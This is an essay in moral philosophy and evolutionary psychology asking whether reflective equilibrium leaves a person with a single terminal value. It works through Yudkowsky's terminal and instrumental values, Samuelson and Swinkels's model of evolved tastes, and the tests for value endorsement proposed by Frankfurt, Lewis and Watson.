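# Evolved drives, endorsed values, and whether reflection leaves only one terminal value

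## The question and the ideas it rests on

People want many things, some of them for no further reason, such as company, knowledge, their children's safety, and the respect of their peers. Evolution probably explains much of this variety. People also reflect on what they want, endorsing some of their motives and disowning others. Philosophers have long disagreed about where this reflection would lead someone who finished it. Some expect it to leave only one thing worth having for its own sake, most often pleasure, while others expect it to leave several, none of which derives from anything more basic. The answer matters to anyone choosing between two things they care about, because it determines whether they are trading one real good for another or whether one of the two was never a real good.

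People face such choices in ordinary life. In *White Lies*, an early 2014 post on the discussion site LessWrong, a writer who calls himself Chris recalls seeing a play his girlfriend had worked on as part of the stage crew. When she asked what he thought, he gave vague answers until she pressed him, and then he told her why he thought the acting was bad. She was unhappy, and they broke up shortly afterwards. He thinks the break-up was a good thing for other reasons, but he still regrets that he did not lie. He valued both honesty and her feelings, and he did not manage to serve both that evening.

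One response is that honesty should have given way on that occasion. This is more or less Chris's view. He would lie to spare someone's feelings, but he also wants some areas of life, above all intellectual debate, to stay free of lies. Other people always put honesty first. Chris wrote with such people in mind, including a man at a meetup who announced before a game of Resistance, in which some players win by deceiving the rest, that he never lied even in games. That man may still care about other people's feelings, but less than he cares about honesty. A more drastic response is to conclude that only one of the two values ever mattered for its own sake. Perhaps honesty is worth having only because lies tend to hurt people when they come out, in which case someone who tells a harmless lie has lost nothing. The first two responses keep both values, and the dispute is over whether careful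 thought pushes people towards the third, which keeps only one.

### Drives and values

A drive is a lasting disposition that moves a creature towards some kind of object or activity. It either evolved or developed from something that evolved. Hunger is a drive, and so is the urge to favour one's own group, which people now feel for football clubs as well as for kin. Someone can have a strong drive without approving of it, and many people who feel group loyalty think it is a poor guide to how they should treat strangers.

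Reflective endorsement means standing by a motive after considering it, its origin and its consequences. A nurse commenting under *White Lies* described a desire she did not endorse. When an intensive care patient rings for the third time in fifteen minutes, embarrassed to be a nuisance, she says she does not mind. She is hungry and badly wants her break, but she does not endorse wanting it, because she wants patients to call about every little thing. By her rough estimate, one call in ten is very important and the rest are trivial. She says she lies about her first-order desires and tells the truth about her second-order ones, that is, her desires about which desires to have. Presumably she has no objection to hunger as such. People can disown a drive in one setting and endorse it in another, which makes it awkward to sort drives into fixed groups of endorsed and disowned.

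A terminal value is something a person values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person values only because it leads to something else. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007) illustrates the difference with a woman who has pneumonia and whose sibling wants to give her penicillin. The sibling wants her to have the drug only because it could save her life, and would fight just as hard to keep it from her if it would kill her. The sibling's desire for her to live does not depend on a further result in this way.

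English uses the word "want" for both, so Yudkowsky sets up a small decision system that keeps them apart. It has four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, or the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, or do not;
- a utility function, which gives each outcome a number: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which gives the chance of each outcome under each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets the drug and 0.3 if she does not.

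The system scores each action by multiplying the utility of every outcome by its probability under that action and adding up the results:

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A), summed over all outcomes O.

Penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Doing nothing scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The system picks the action with the higher score, so it gives penicillin.

Yudkowsky wants to treat terminal and instrumental values as separate types, in the sense that a strict programming language won't let a programmer use one type in place of another. Terminal values live in the utility function, which applies only to outcomes. Actions have expected utility, which the system calculates from the utilities and probabilities of their possible outcomes. Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but they are different kinds of quantity. This simple model has no instrumental values, because each action leads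 directly to an outcome. They appear once the model includes intermediate steps. For example, someone who wants chocolate pockets the car keys in order to drive to the shop. If they then hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, they take the keys out again, because they wanted the keys only while they believed the shop had chocolate.

This suggests that we can tell the two apart by changing the belief and seeing whether the person still wants the same thing. Yudkowsky does not think this test is easy to apply. A person may want to ban guns to reduce crime, then notice that reducing crime matters only for the sake of people's lives and happiness. An opponent may value freedom as a terminal value or as a means to something else. People do not store a record of how their values came to depend on one another, and the hypothetical dilemmas they use to try to reconstruct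 it can mislead them.

A value can be terminal even when another value outweighs it. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, the sibling would let her die, and could still value her life for its own sake. Yudkowsky's system treats "she recovers and then the Earth is destroyed" as one complete outcome with one utility, in which her survival is still good and the rest is overwhelmingly bad. Likewise, the fact that Chris, in the play, would now choose to lie is no evidence that he cares about honesty only as a means.

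### Utility functions

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Take three ways the evening at the theatre could have ended. Chris finds a tactful way to be honest and his girlfriend is content; he lies and she is content; he is blunt and she is hurt. If he prefers them in that order, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 will represent his preferences. (Where chance comes in, as with the penicillin, the gaps between the numbers matter too.)

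The numbers fit equally well whether Chris values honesty and his girlfriend's happiness separately or values only her happiness and thinks honest criticism serves it in the long run. The nurse similarly points out that a friend who is told her awful haircut looks good learns nothing that would help her get a better one next time. To find out which explanation is right, one would have to ask about cases in which the truth could never do his girlfriend any good.

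The definition also does not require the outcomes to be states of mind. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who holds that a mother helps her son only for the happiness of believing he is well. Someone objects that mothers have died pushing their sons out of the path of a truck. The philosopher answers that such a mother must have attached a feeling of importance to the decision. Yudkowsky calls this a type error. The philosopher's claim was about which outcomes she values, and how she felt about an action does not support it. If she acts to bring about a future in which her son is alive and she is not, then she valued his being alive.

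### Reflective equilibrium

People who talk about the end of reflection usually mean reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's particular judgements and general principles fit together after each has been revised in light of the other. Nelson Goodman described this mutual correction in the 1950s for rules of inference. People give up a rule if it licenses an inference they cannot accept, and they give up an inference if it breaks a rule they will not change. John Rawls named the idea and made it part of moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For someone in Chris's position, the principle might be "never lie" and the judgement "I should have lied about the play". He can narrow the principle, or keep it and decide that his regret is a mistake.

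The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls began only from considered judgements, which people make when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose by the answer. He also set aside judgements that people hold with little confidence. That last filter is contentious, and it matters for counting values because it can remove a value before reflection has a chance to support it. For example, a person may feel only faintly that beauty matters, yet find on reflection a principle that supports the feeling.

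In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that match his existing judgements, which he revises only slightly. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, he considers every principle that might plausibly fit, the arguments for and against each, and any relevant psychology, biology or economics, and he may revise any of his initial judgements. Someone who begins with six apparent values will probably end the narrow process with about six, but the wide process might leave him with one, or with a different six. Rawls thought that a person's sense of justice may or may not change radically along the way. He also doubted that anyone could ever complete the process, so claims about what people would value in wide equilibrium concern a state nobody has reached.

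Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, guarded against circular reasoning by requiring that the background theories have some support other than the moral judgements they are meant to support. For example, someone might discard honesty and friendship because a theory of human motivation implies that only pleasure matters. If he believes the theory because it already seemed to him that only pleasure matters, it gives him no further reason to discard them.

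On this account, equilibrium is a fit between judgements and principles, with no set number of principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as principles together with rules of priority among them, and Rawls arrived at two principles of justice. So having several values does not by itself put a person out of equilibrium, and anyone who thinks it does needs a further argument.

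### Monism and pluralism

Value monism is the view that exactly one thing is valuable for its own sake. The best-known form is hedonism, which holds that only pleasure is good for its own sake and only pain is bad for its own sake. A hedonist can value friendship, music and honest government highly, but only for the pleasure they bring or the pain they prevent.

Value pluralism is the view that several things are valuable for their own sake and none reduces to another. Commenters under *White Lies* argued over a case that shows how this differs from hedonism. A man is tested to see whether he could give a kidney to his sick brother or sister. He confides to the doctor that he does not want to donate and came only because his family pressed him. (One commenter believed that doctors then lie and report that he is not a match; another replied that they say only that no suitable donor is available,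 whatever the reason.) A pluralist would weigh the patient's life, the man's authority over his own body, peace in the family and the doctor's honesty as separate considerations. A hedonist would count these four only insofar as they affect how much pleasure and pain each course of action would bring.

One commenter did a quick calculation of this sort, weighing the patient's life against the donor's annoyance, and sided with the patient, then added that the case was close to those in which utilitarianism "fails horribly". Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, counting everybody's. It is different from a utility function, which only represents what somebody prefers and can belong to a person who does not care about welfare at all. A pluralist who puts great weight on life could agree with the commenter's calculation, so a verdict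 on a single case rarely shows which kind of theory produced it.

### The exchange under "White Lies"

In another thread under the same post, two people argued about whether value is simple or complex. One, blacktrance, held that value is much simpler than people's apparent values suggest. The other replied that evolution could not give early animals a single aim and leave them to work out the means, so it had to build in the means directly, and because many different things help a creature reproduce, people ended up caring about many different things.

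1. Values are drives, but not all drives are values. The two came to agree on this, after the other commenter had argued that a value must be something that moves people to act and blacktrance had offered tribalism as a drive that is not a value.
2. Reflection leaves one value. This is blacktrance's claim. Most people seem to have several terminal values, on this view, only because they have not reached reflective equilibrium.
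3. A combination of values can fill the place of one. This is the other commenter's reply: a weighted sum of several values can sit in a utility function exactly where a single value would, so there is nothing inconsistent in having several.

The reply contradicts blacktrance's claim less directly than it seems to. It shows that a person may keep several values without incoherence, which removes one reason to expect reflection to reduce them. But people give up many things they could coherently have kept, and careful thought might still lead someone to drop all but one value. So blacktrance needs to explain how reflection would lead to that result. The explanation blacktrance gave was that people set conflicting intuitions against each other until one gives way. When the other commenter pressed the point, blacktrance conceded that thinking about trade-offs does not by itself guarantee a single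 value, but maintained that people who face the tensions squarely will end up with one.

### How many values, and whether everyone reaches the same ones

The other commenter also complained that the result of such reflection may depend on the order in which a person meets the thought experiments. This is a fair worry, but it is separate from how many values remain at the end.

Reduction to one value is the claim that a person who finishes reflecting holds a single terminal value. Convergence on one endpoint is the claim that reflection ends in the same place whatever its order or starting point, however many values are found there. Convergence can fail between people, when two of them reflect equally well and finish apart. It can also fail within one life, if the same person would have finished elsewhere after reading the same books in a different order. Neither claim implies the other, and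 all four combinations are possible:

| | All routes end in the same place | Different routes end in different places |
|---|---|---|
| One terminal value remains | Everyone finishes valuing only pleasure | One person finishes valuing only pleasure, another only knowledge |
| Several terminal values remain | Everyone finishes valuing honesty, kindness and knowledge, with the same weights | One person finishes valuing honesty and kindness, another knowledge and loyalty |

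Evidence for one claim is therefore easy to mistake for evidence about the other. If the order of the examples changes which values people end up with, that counts against convergence, but each person may still end up with only one value. If people from very different backgrounds ended up with the same list of five, that would support convergence, but reduction would be false. Convergence can also be partial. Two people might agree on the list but disagree about the weights, and would then disagree about a case like the kidney even though they share every value that bears on it.

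Which failure is worse depends on what one wants from reflection. Someone who only wants a clear way to decide might be happy with a single value and not much mind if other people have different ones. Disagreement is a bigger problem for people who think moral truth is whatever reflection would arrive at. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this view and wonders what kind of inquiry reflection could be if its object is just its own endpoint. If reflection left one person valuing only pleasure and another valuing only knowledge, people who hold the view would have to say that there are two moral truths, or that one of them had reflected badly. They would not have this difficulty if everyone arrived at the same five values.

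## Whether values are drives

The two commenters under *White Lies* came to agree that values are drives. If they were right, and evolution left people with many drives, then everyone begins reflecting with many candidate terminal values, and anyone who expects reflection to leave only one has to explain what happens to the rest.

### The argument from motivation

Blacktrance's example of tribalism shows only that some drives are not values, which is no objection to the claim that every value is a drive. The other commenter's argument for that claim runs as follows:

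1. Values move people to choose one act over another.
2. Whatever moves people to choose one act over another is a drive.
3. Therefore values are drives.

The commenter challenged anyone who disagreed to explain what values do in the brain, and what selected for them, if they are not drives. They might be by-products of selection for something else, which biologists call spandrels. But if values have some function other than moving people to act, it is odd that people act on them. And if they do move people to act, refusing to call them drives looks like a dispute about a word. The commenter was willing to replace "drives" with a nonsense word and make the same argument.

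If "drive" means anything that moves people to choose one act over another, premise 2 is true by definition, but far too many things count as drives. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, the sibling's belief about the drug determines the choice, but nobody would call that belief a drive. A passing wish to pocket the car keys would also count under this definition, though it isn't a drive either. If drives are instead lasting dispositions that beliefs only steer, premise 2 is a substantial claim that all the motivation behind people's choices comes from such dispositions. Nietzsche, who traced people's values to their drives, thought something similar, but many philosophers do not.

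The question about selection is harder to answer than the question about function, and less depends on it. The anthropologist Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that calling a trait an adaptation implies that particular features of past environments lasted long enough for selection to work on them. So someone who thinks honesty evolved by selection needs evidence about how human ancestors lived. A woman can be quite sure that honesty motivates her without that evidence. Even if nobody ever finds it, honesty may still be a drive, because one drive can grow out of another.

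### Why evolution left people with many drives

Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, so the best design for an animal might seem to be a single desire to leave descendants, together with enough intelligence to work out the rest. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky describes such a creature. It would eat because it believed food was necessary for reproduction, and it would give up sweets as soon as it learned they reduced its chances of reproducing. It would have no interest in sex with contraception. Some people object that a creature without a separate drive to eat would starve. Yudkowsky replies that it will eat if it knows that it will otherwise starve and that the starved leave no descendants. The same applies to curiosity, since a creature that knew its ancestors had left more offspring by exploring for no particular reason would explore too.

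He concludes that the creature is possible in principle, then asks why nothing like it evolved. One obstacle is how much it would have to know. People have had the concept of natural selection for less than two centuries, and biologists worked out the full range of things that affect reproductive success, such as returning favours, much more recently. Without this knowledge, an ancestor who set out to maximise descendants would have done it badly.

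The other obstacle is the order in which these abilities evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. An animal cannot foresee that fat eaten in autumn will carry it through the winter to breed in spring, but it can enjoy the taste of fat and learn which prey has the most. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already found rewarding. That took a fairly small change to the brain. Replacing all those rewards with one explicit aim would have meant rebuilding the brain, and selection does not redesign everything at once.

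LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Selection cannot adjust one animal's behaviour to suit its situation. If taste buds did maximise fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. Instead, taste buds still respond as they did when calories were scarce. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) claims more generally that today's conditions do nothing to explain how organisms are built. When an animal's behaviour helps it reproduce, that is because past selection shaped the animal and the present happens to resemble the past.

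Executing adaptations and maximising fitness describe the same behaviour while conditions stay the same, but not when conditions change. A couple who use contraception for thirty years are acting on several evolved drives, and nobody would predict their behaviour by asking what would leave the most descendants. One could object that the contrast is false, since a chess program wins by executing instructions and perhaps an organism maximises fitness by executing adaptations in the same way, but the couple's adaptations are not maximising their fitness.

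This is the fuller form of the subgoal argument that the commenter used against blacktrance. "Subgoal" is a slightly misleading word for the things evolution made rewarding. Food, company and status are steps towards reproduction in a biologist's explanation of why people want them. The people themselves mostly do not want them for the sake of reproduction, and many would go on wanting them after deciding to have no children. By the test of changing the belief and seeing whether the want remains, these are ends. (Whether their origin discredits them is a separate matter.)

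### A creature that misjudges its chances

In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) used a small model to show when it is advantageous to reward a means directly. A creature finds food and either eats it or leaves it. The creature succeeds if it survives long enough to reproduce, which happens with probability p if it eats and q if it doesn't. These probabilities vary with the circumstances, because eating may involve risks, such as a rival guarding the food, and going hungry may be more or less dangerous.

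The creature does not observe p and q themselves. It gets a signal about each and turns both signals into estimates by the same rule. Success is worth 1 to it and failure is worth 0. Eating may also be worth something in itself, and the model calls this amount y. The creature eats when

y + (its estimate of p) > (its estimate of q).

If y is 0, the creature eats only when it thinks eating will improve its chances. If y is positive, it also likes food. Mutations vary y, and the creatures whose y brings the most success come to dominate the population.

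In one of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and q is always 1/3. The creature reads p perfectly, but its estimate of q is a random number between 0 and 1. It therefore knows exactly what the meal will do for it but knows nothing about how dangerous it is to go without.

Suppose p is 0.5. The creature ought to eat, because 0.5 is more than 1/3. If its random estimate of q is 0.7, a creature with no taste for food walks away. A creature with y = 1/3 adds that to p, compares 0.83 with 0.7, and eats. The taste also leads to mistakes. If p is 0.2 and the estimate of q is 0.4, a creature without the taste rightly leaves the food, but one with it compares 0.53 with 0.4 and wrongly eats.

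To see why the taste is worth having on balance, consider what a slight increase in y does. It changes the choice only on occasions when the creature is almost undecided. With y = 0, those are the occasions when p is about equal to the random estimate of q. On such occasions p is 1/2 on average, well above the true q of 1/3, so a push towards eating helps. As y increases, the creature becomes undecided about worse and worse meals. Its estimate of q can never exceed 1, so p on these occasions lies between 0 and 1 − y, and averages (1 − y)/2. The push stops helping once this average has fallen to the true value of q:

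(1 − y)/2 = 1/3, which gives y = 1/3.

Averaging over every possible p and every possible estimate gives the creature's overall chance of success:

| Creature | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Never eats | 33.3% |
| Always eats | 50.0% |
| Follows its estimates, with no taste for food | 50.0% |
| Follows its estimates, with y = 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Knows p and q, with no taste for food | 55.6% |
| Knows p and q, with y = 1/3 | 50.0% |

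The creature that cares only about success does no better than one that eats everything it finds. Giving the first creature a liking for food recovers a little under half of what it loses through ignorance. The same liking would harm a creature that knew both probabilities, by making it eat every time.

The general result has the same form. Whatever the pattern of signals, the best y satisfies

E[p − q | estimated difference between p and q = −y] = 0,

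which means that when the creature is undecided, eating and not eating must on average be equally good for it. The best y is 0 only if the creature is right, on average, when it thinks its two options are equally good. A creature that reads its situation flawlessly always meets this condition, and it should care about success and nothing else. So the model supports both halves of what Yudkowsky says: a single aim would be best for a creature with enough knowledge, and direct rewards are better for the creatures that actually evolved.

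Samuelson and Swinkels think it is much harder for selection to improve the creature's beliefs than to adjust its desires. If some animals like carrots a bit more than others, selection can favour the ones whose liking works out best, however complicated the reasons. It can't so easily build knowledge of vitamin A into a brain. A better rule for turning signals into estimates would not remove the need for tastes either. In the example, any one rule makes y = 0 the best setting for only one value of q, and an animal meets many kinds of situation. An animal also can't learn everything it needs from experience, since many good years in a row do not rule out a famine in the next. They also mention Arthur Robson's earlier suggestion that an animal has so few offspring that it could hardly learn which foods were good by counting its offspring.

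If the model is right, the strength of a drive is a poor guide to what a creature values. The best reward for an action depends on how badly the creature misjudges the action in close cases, not on how important the action is. Courtship needs no reward of its own if an animal likes sex and knows how to get it. Few people would say they value blinking, yet the urge to blink soon becomes irresistible, probably because our ancestors almost never had good information that they should stop blinking.

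Samuelson and Swinkels extend the model to explain temptation. An ancestor's judgment that a hunting trip was too dangerous was probably worth trusting. His judgment that food was plentiful enough to pass up a steak in front of him was less reliable, because famine might return. Selection could have handled this by making an uneaten steak unpleasant to look at, which would push him to eat it without pushing him to hunt in bad conditions. The same mechanism would explain why people find cashews hard to resist on the coffee table but easy to leave in the pantry. Seeing the bowl can make someone want the cashews more without making them think the cashews are any better.

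The model is very simple, with one choice, one rule for forming estimates, and a selection process that finds the best y. It shows that rewarding a means directly can be advantageous. How many separate rewards people have is an empirical question, though a creature that makes different mistakes about food, mates, danger and allies would presumably do best with a different reward for each. The paper also suggests that selection can distinguish only a limited number of situations, so the number of rewards should be small compared with the variety of situations people face.

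### Values that no longer move anyone

People sometimes keep a value that has stopped moving them. This is a problem for Premise 1, which looks like the safest part of the argument. The philosopher Michael Stocker, in "Desiring the Bad" (1979), observed that tiredness, illness, apathy and despair can take away a person's desire for things she still believes to be good. A depressed mother may think that her children's happiness matters as much as ever and still be unable to get up and make their breakfast. If valuing their happiness meant being moved by it, she would have stopped valuing it when she became ill, and most people who know her would deny that she had.

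The natural reply is that a drive is a disposition, and a disposition can survive while something blocks it. When fever takes away a patient's appetite, we wouldn't conclude that he has lost the drive to eat. If the mother recovers and starts making breakfast again without anyone persuading her that her children matter, the disposition was probably there throughout. Premise 1 then needs only a small change, to say that values dispose people to choose some acts over others, though bad conditions may prevent those choices.

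A value that would not move a person under any conditions is harder to describe as a drive. Imagine a man who played the cello until he was twenty, gave it up, and at sixty still says that music is one of the finest things in life. He never listens to music, does not miss it, and wouldn't pay a penny to save the local orchestra. We could say that he believes music is valuable but does not value it himself, as many people do with opera or Latin. Or we could say that valuing is a kind of judgement, and that he values music because he judges it this way. T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has a version of this second view, in which to value something is to see oneself as having reasons to take certain positive attitudes towards it and to act in certain ways. People who value something in this sense will usually act on it, but their being moved is a result of the valuing, not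 part of it.

The first description seems more useful for counting terminal values, because the question arose for people torn between two things they care about, and the cellist is not drawn to music in that way. But the judgement view also challenges premise 2, and that challenge is harder to dismiss. A woman might give to famine relief because she judges that strangers' suffering is a reason to help, even though she has no standing urge to help them. David Hume held that reason alone could never move anyone in this way, but philosophers who follow Kant think that it can.

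Some recent work on the brain would, if correct, provide a mechanism for Hume's view. Steven Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) suggests that when people reason about morality, they go through a series of thoughts and find some appealing and others not. Byrnes attributes much of this appeal to two innate sources of reward. One makes people feel good when their friends are happy and bad when their friends suffer. The other makes it pleasant to have the approval of people they like or admire. If he is right, a drive already backs the woman's judgement that suffering is a reason to help, and without that drive the judgement would not appeal to her.

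Byrnes offers this as a hypothesis, and it would not settle the matter even if it were true. People also do arithmetic with evolved brains, and that does not make a sum a drive. A Kantian could grant that the woman would never have reached her judgement without sympathy, but maintain that the judgement itself motivated her once she had reached it. The broad definition of a drive makes this less of a problem for the commenter's conclusion. If the judgement lasts and reliably disposes her to help, it is a lasting disposition that grew from something evolution built, so it counts as a drive. The Kantian would probably accept this use of the word but complain that it explains very little.

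### Learned values

Many of the things people value did not exist when human drives evolved. Chess, for example, is about fifteen hundred years old. Suppose a girl learns it from her grandfather and at first plays mainly for his company and praise. Twenty years later he is dead, and she spends her evenings alone, playing through old games. Natural selection never favoured any of her ancestors for loving chess. Is her love of chess a drive, or has it only grown from one?

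Byrnes distinguishes rewards, innate drives and desires. He uses "reward" to mean a signal in the brain, so cheese is not a reward, though eating it causes reward signals in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a circuit that produces such signals, located in the hypothalamus or the brainstem, two old regions deep in the brain. He thinks humans probably have dozens. A desire is a learned idea that now seems good as an end in itself because it was active just before a reward arrived. Wanting world peace and wanting a nap are both desires in this sense. Byrnes would therefore call the woman's love of chess a desire. Her innate drives would include whatever made her grandfather's approval feel good, and perhaps a drive to play. If "drive" means "innate drive", most of the values people argue about, including honesty, are not drives.

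This assumes that chess has become an end for her. She might still be playing for the sake of something else, such as the memory of being praised. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews the evidence that learning can create new ends as well as new means. The clearest evidence comes from a 2005 experiment on rats by Parkinson and colleagues. They showed the rats a visual cue and then gave them sugar water, until the rats associated the two. Next they made the sugar unappealing by giving the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which made them sick. Finally they gave the rats a lever that produced the cue but no sugar. The rats pressed the lever, which they would have had no reason to do if they had wanted the cue only as a sign of sugar.

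In an older experiment, from 1980, Robert Rescorla added a further step. He taught rats that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After he made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. Their response to the tone, which was further from the food, therefore depended less on the food's value. Rescorla measured automatic responses, and as Rigoli notes, nobody has yet tested whether rats would work to hear the tone. The result may also not apply to people. But the same thing could plausibly happen to a chess player who begins by liking praise, comes to like winning because it brings praise, and ends up liking a well-played endgame whether or not anyone is watching.

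People may also pick up ends from one another. Rigoli describes a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc whenever they answered correctly. The discs did not improve their performance until they had watched other children receive discs. Nobody had paired the discs with food or praise, so Rigoli thinks the children adopted an end that they believed the others had. He calls this the best evidence so far for such learning, but admits that there are few such studies. The result could also be explained if the children simply wanted what the others had, in which case the discs were a means to keeping up with them.

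Byrnes holds that a desire persists only while it reflects a lasting pattern in what the brain rewards, and that people promptly unlearn it when it no longer predicts a reward. Parkinson's rats don't contradict him, because they had never seen the cue fail to bring sugar until the final test and so had little chance to unlearn anything. Rigoli reports that animals gradually stop working for a cue that is never again followed by a natural reward. He also mentions that an automatic response that has died out in one setting can return in another, which suggests its value may only have been dormant. No one has tested whether this holds for learned ends.

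Human ethical values seem more durable. Rigoli cites several studies in which people formed their values in childhood and adolescence and mostly kept them as adults. Byrnes could explain this without giving up his claim, because he thinks that people can get rewards just from thinking. In his example, genes can build a brain that reacts to the sight of a large spider, but they cannot build a detector for a spider that someone only has reason to believe is nearby. The brain has to generalise from seeing a spider to thinking about one, and then it produces a real signal in both cases. If that is how it works, someone who values peace or honesty may get a small reward every time she thinks about it, which would sustain the desire for decades.

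It would not follow that she values honesty for the sake of the reward. What sustains a desire is different from what the desire is for. The chess player might lose her love of the game after ten years of finding it tedious, and in that sense it depends on her enjoyment. But when she plays, she is trying to find the best move and may never think about enjoyment. Hedonists will answer that enjoyment was what mattered to her all along. Their case needs its own discussion, partly because wanting something and liking it can occur separately.

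Rigoli suggests that the capacity to form new ends evolved because planning takes a lot of computation. In chess, his example, nobody can think through every continuation. An animal has the same trouble with hunting, and it can search much less if it treats something that is usually useful as good in itself. Rigoli distinguishes this from having a subgoal. A man who goes into business to get rich has a subgoal, and will drop it if he finds a quicker way to get rich. If business had become an end for him, he would not drop it for that reason. Samuelson and Swinkels give a similar explanation, but in theirs selection attaches rewards to useful things over many generations because creatures misjudge their situations. In Rigoli's, individuals learn to value useful things in this way within a lifetime because they cannot compute enough.

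The evidence is thinnest for abstract values, which matter most here. The experiments concern lights, tones and plastic discs. Rigoli thinks somebody who has learned to like attending services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents might generalise from these and come to value tradition as such, but he calls this speculative. He says nobody has tested whether an abstract idea such as generosity can become an end in this way.

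A more careful and defensible version of the commenter's claim is therefore that whatever a person values, in the sense of being disposed to pursue it, is either an innate drive or a lasting disposition that grew out of innate drives through learning, imitation or thought. Not every value is an innate drive, since people value chess, and every value is a drive only if "drive" is defined as anything that influences a choice. Kantians will dispute how much the drives contribute, and the details of how abstract values grow out of them are still mostly guesswork.

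This version makes it harder to reach a single value by appealing to biology. Even if people have only a few innate drives, learning could give them any number of further ends, including some that no ancestor had. But this version does not show that people would keep all of these ends on reflection. The commenter asked blacktrance why humans would have evolved to endorse only one of their drives, but selection need not have settled how many they endorse, just as it did not settle how many games they play. People may have dozens of drives and disown most of them after thinking it over.

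## Which drives count as values

Both commenters would say that tribalism is a drive rather than a value for someone who feels it but disowns it on reflection. Neither explained what endorsing a drive involves. Philosophers have proposed several tests for endorsement, and how many values a person has depends a good deal on which test we use.

An example makes the tests easier to compare. Ruth is a hospital pharmacist with five strong drives:

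- Care for kin: she looks after her sick brother. She wants her love for him to guide what she does, she thinks his welfare is worth her evenings, and she has asked herself whether she should do less and decided that she should not.
- Curiosity: she reads about the history of medicine most nights and thinks it is worth knowing. She has never given a thought to her curiosity itself.
- Status: she loves winning professional prizes, and she wants this ambition to go on driving her. She has never considered whether prizes are worth winning.
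- Revenge: a business partner ruined her father, and she would like to see the man ruined in turn. She wants to go on feeling this way, but she doesn't want to act on it, because she would lose her job. She has never considered whether his ruin would be a good thing.
- Group loyalty: she favours people from her home town, and disapproves of this whenever she notices it.

### Six tests

The broadest view is that the aim of every drive is a value. In *Value, Affect, Drive*, Katsafanas attributes this reading of Nietzsche to John Richardson. A drive organises much of a person's behaviour around one aim, and if one route to it is blocked, the person looks for another. People pursue their values in the same way. By this standard Ruth has five values. Katsafanas objects that an alcoholic may find his own addiction reprehensible. He pursues alcohol as flexibly and persistently as any drive's aim,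 going to a party if the bar is closed, but he hardly seems to value it.

Katsafanas therefore adds a condition. On his reading of Nietzsche, a person values something if and only if a drive gives her a positive "affective orientation" towards it and she "does not disapprove of this affective orientation". An affective orientation is a lasting pattern of feelings, perceptions and thoughts. Ruth's curiosity, for instance, makes old medical books catch her eye in shop windows. The pattern has to come from a drive because passing attractions are too brief to be values. Someone who fancied skydiving once and never thought of it again did not value it, even at that moment. Disapproval can range from judging the thing worthless to feeling vaguely doubtful about wanting it.

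Other readers of Nietzsche hold that a person values something only if she regards her attraction to it as justified, or at least feels that it accords with her conscience. Katsafanas thinks this requires too much. Nietzsche describes a Christian who opposes bigamy out of habit and has never looked for reasons, and it would be odd to deny that this man values monogamy. If valuing requires only that a person not disapprove of her attraction, then she also values what her drives aim at by default, and it takes work to stop. Ruth has done that work only for group loyalty, so she has four values.

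David Lewis set a stricter test in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), where he held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is an addict who desires his high but wishes he didn't. The addict doesn't desire a clear head but would like to, so Lewis concludes that he values it. Ruth wants to go on caring about her brother, her prizes and her revenge, but she has no desires about her curiosity. By this test she has three values, and curiosity isn't one of them.

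Wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel a craving for their drug to understand them better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and may even make sure that he can't. A person has what Frankfurt calls a "second-order volition" when he wants a particular desire to move him to act. Frankfurt describes two addicts with the same physical condition who both always give in. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to win. The other, a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires wins, though he may plan cleverly how to get the drug. Frankfurt was explaining what makes someone a person, but his distinction also works as a test of values. Ruth doesn't want to act on her grudge, so revenge fails the test, and she has two values, status and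 her brother's welfare.

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, thinks that desires about desires don't determine what a person values. People mostly ask which course of action is most worth pursuing, and only later, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. For Watson, to value something is to think it good, and a person's values are the ends and principles that she would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as defining a good and defensible life. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a small good outweighed by the harm.

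Watson also compares two men who reject sex. One decides that celibacy will give him the most fulfilling life, but admits that he is giving up something good. The other thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and that he loses nothing by resisting them. Only the first man values sex. The comparison shows the difference between a value that is outweighed by another and a drive that was never a value. Ruth thinks that knowing the history of medicine is worthwhile, so her curiosity now counts as a value. She has formed no judgement about prizes or revenge. She again has two values, but not the same two as on Frankfurt's test.

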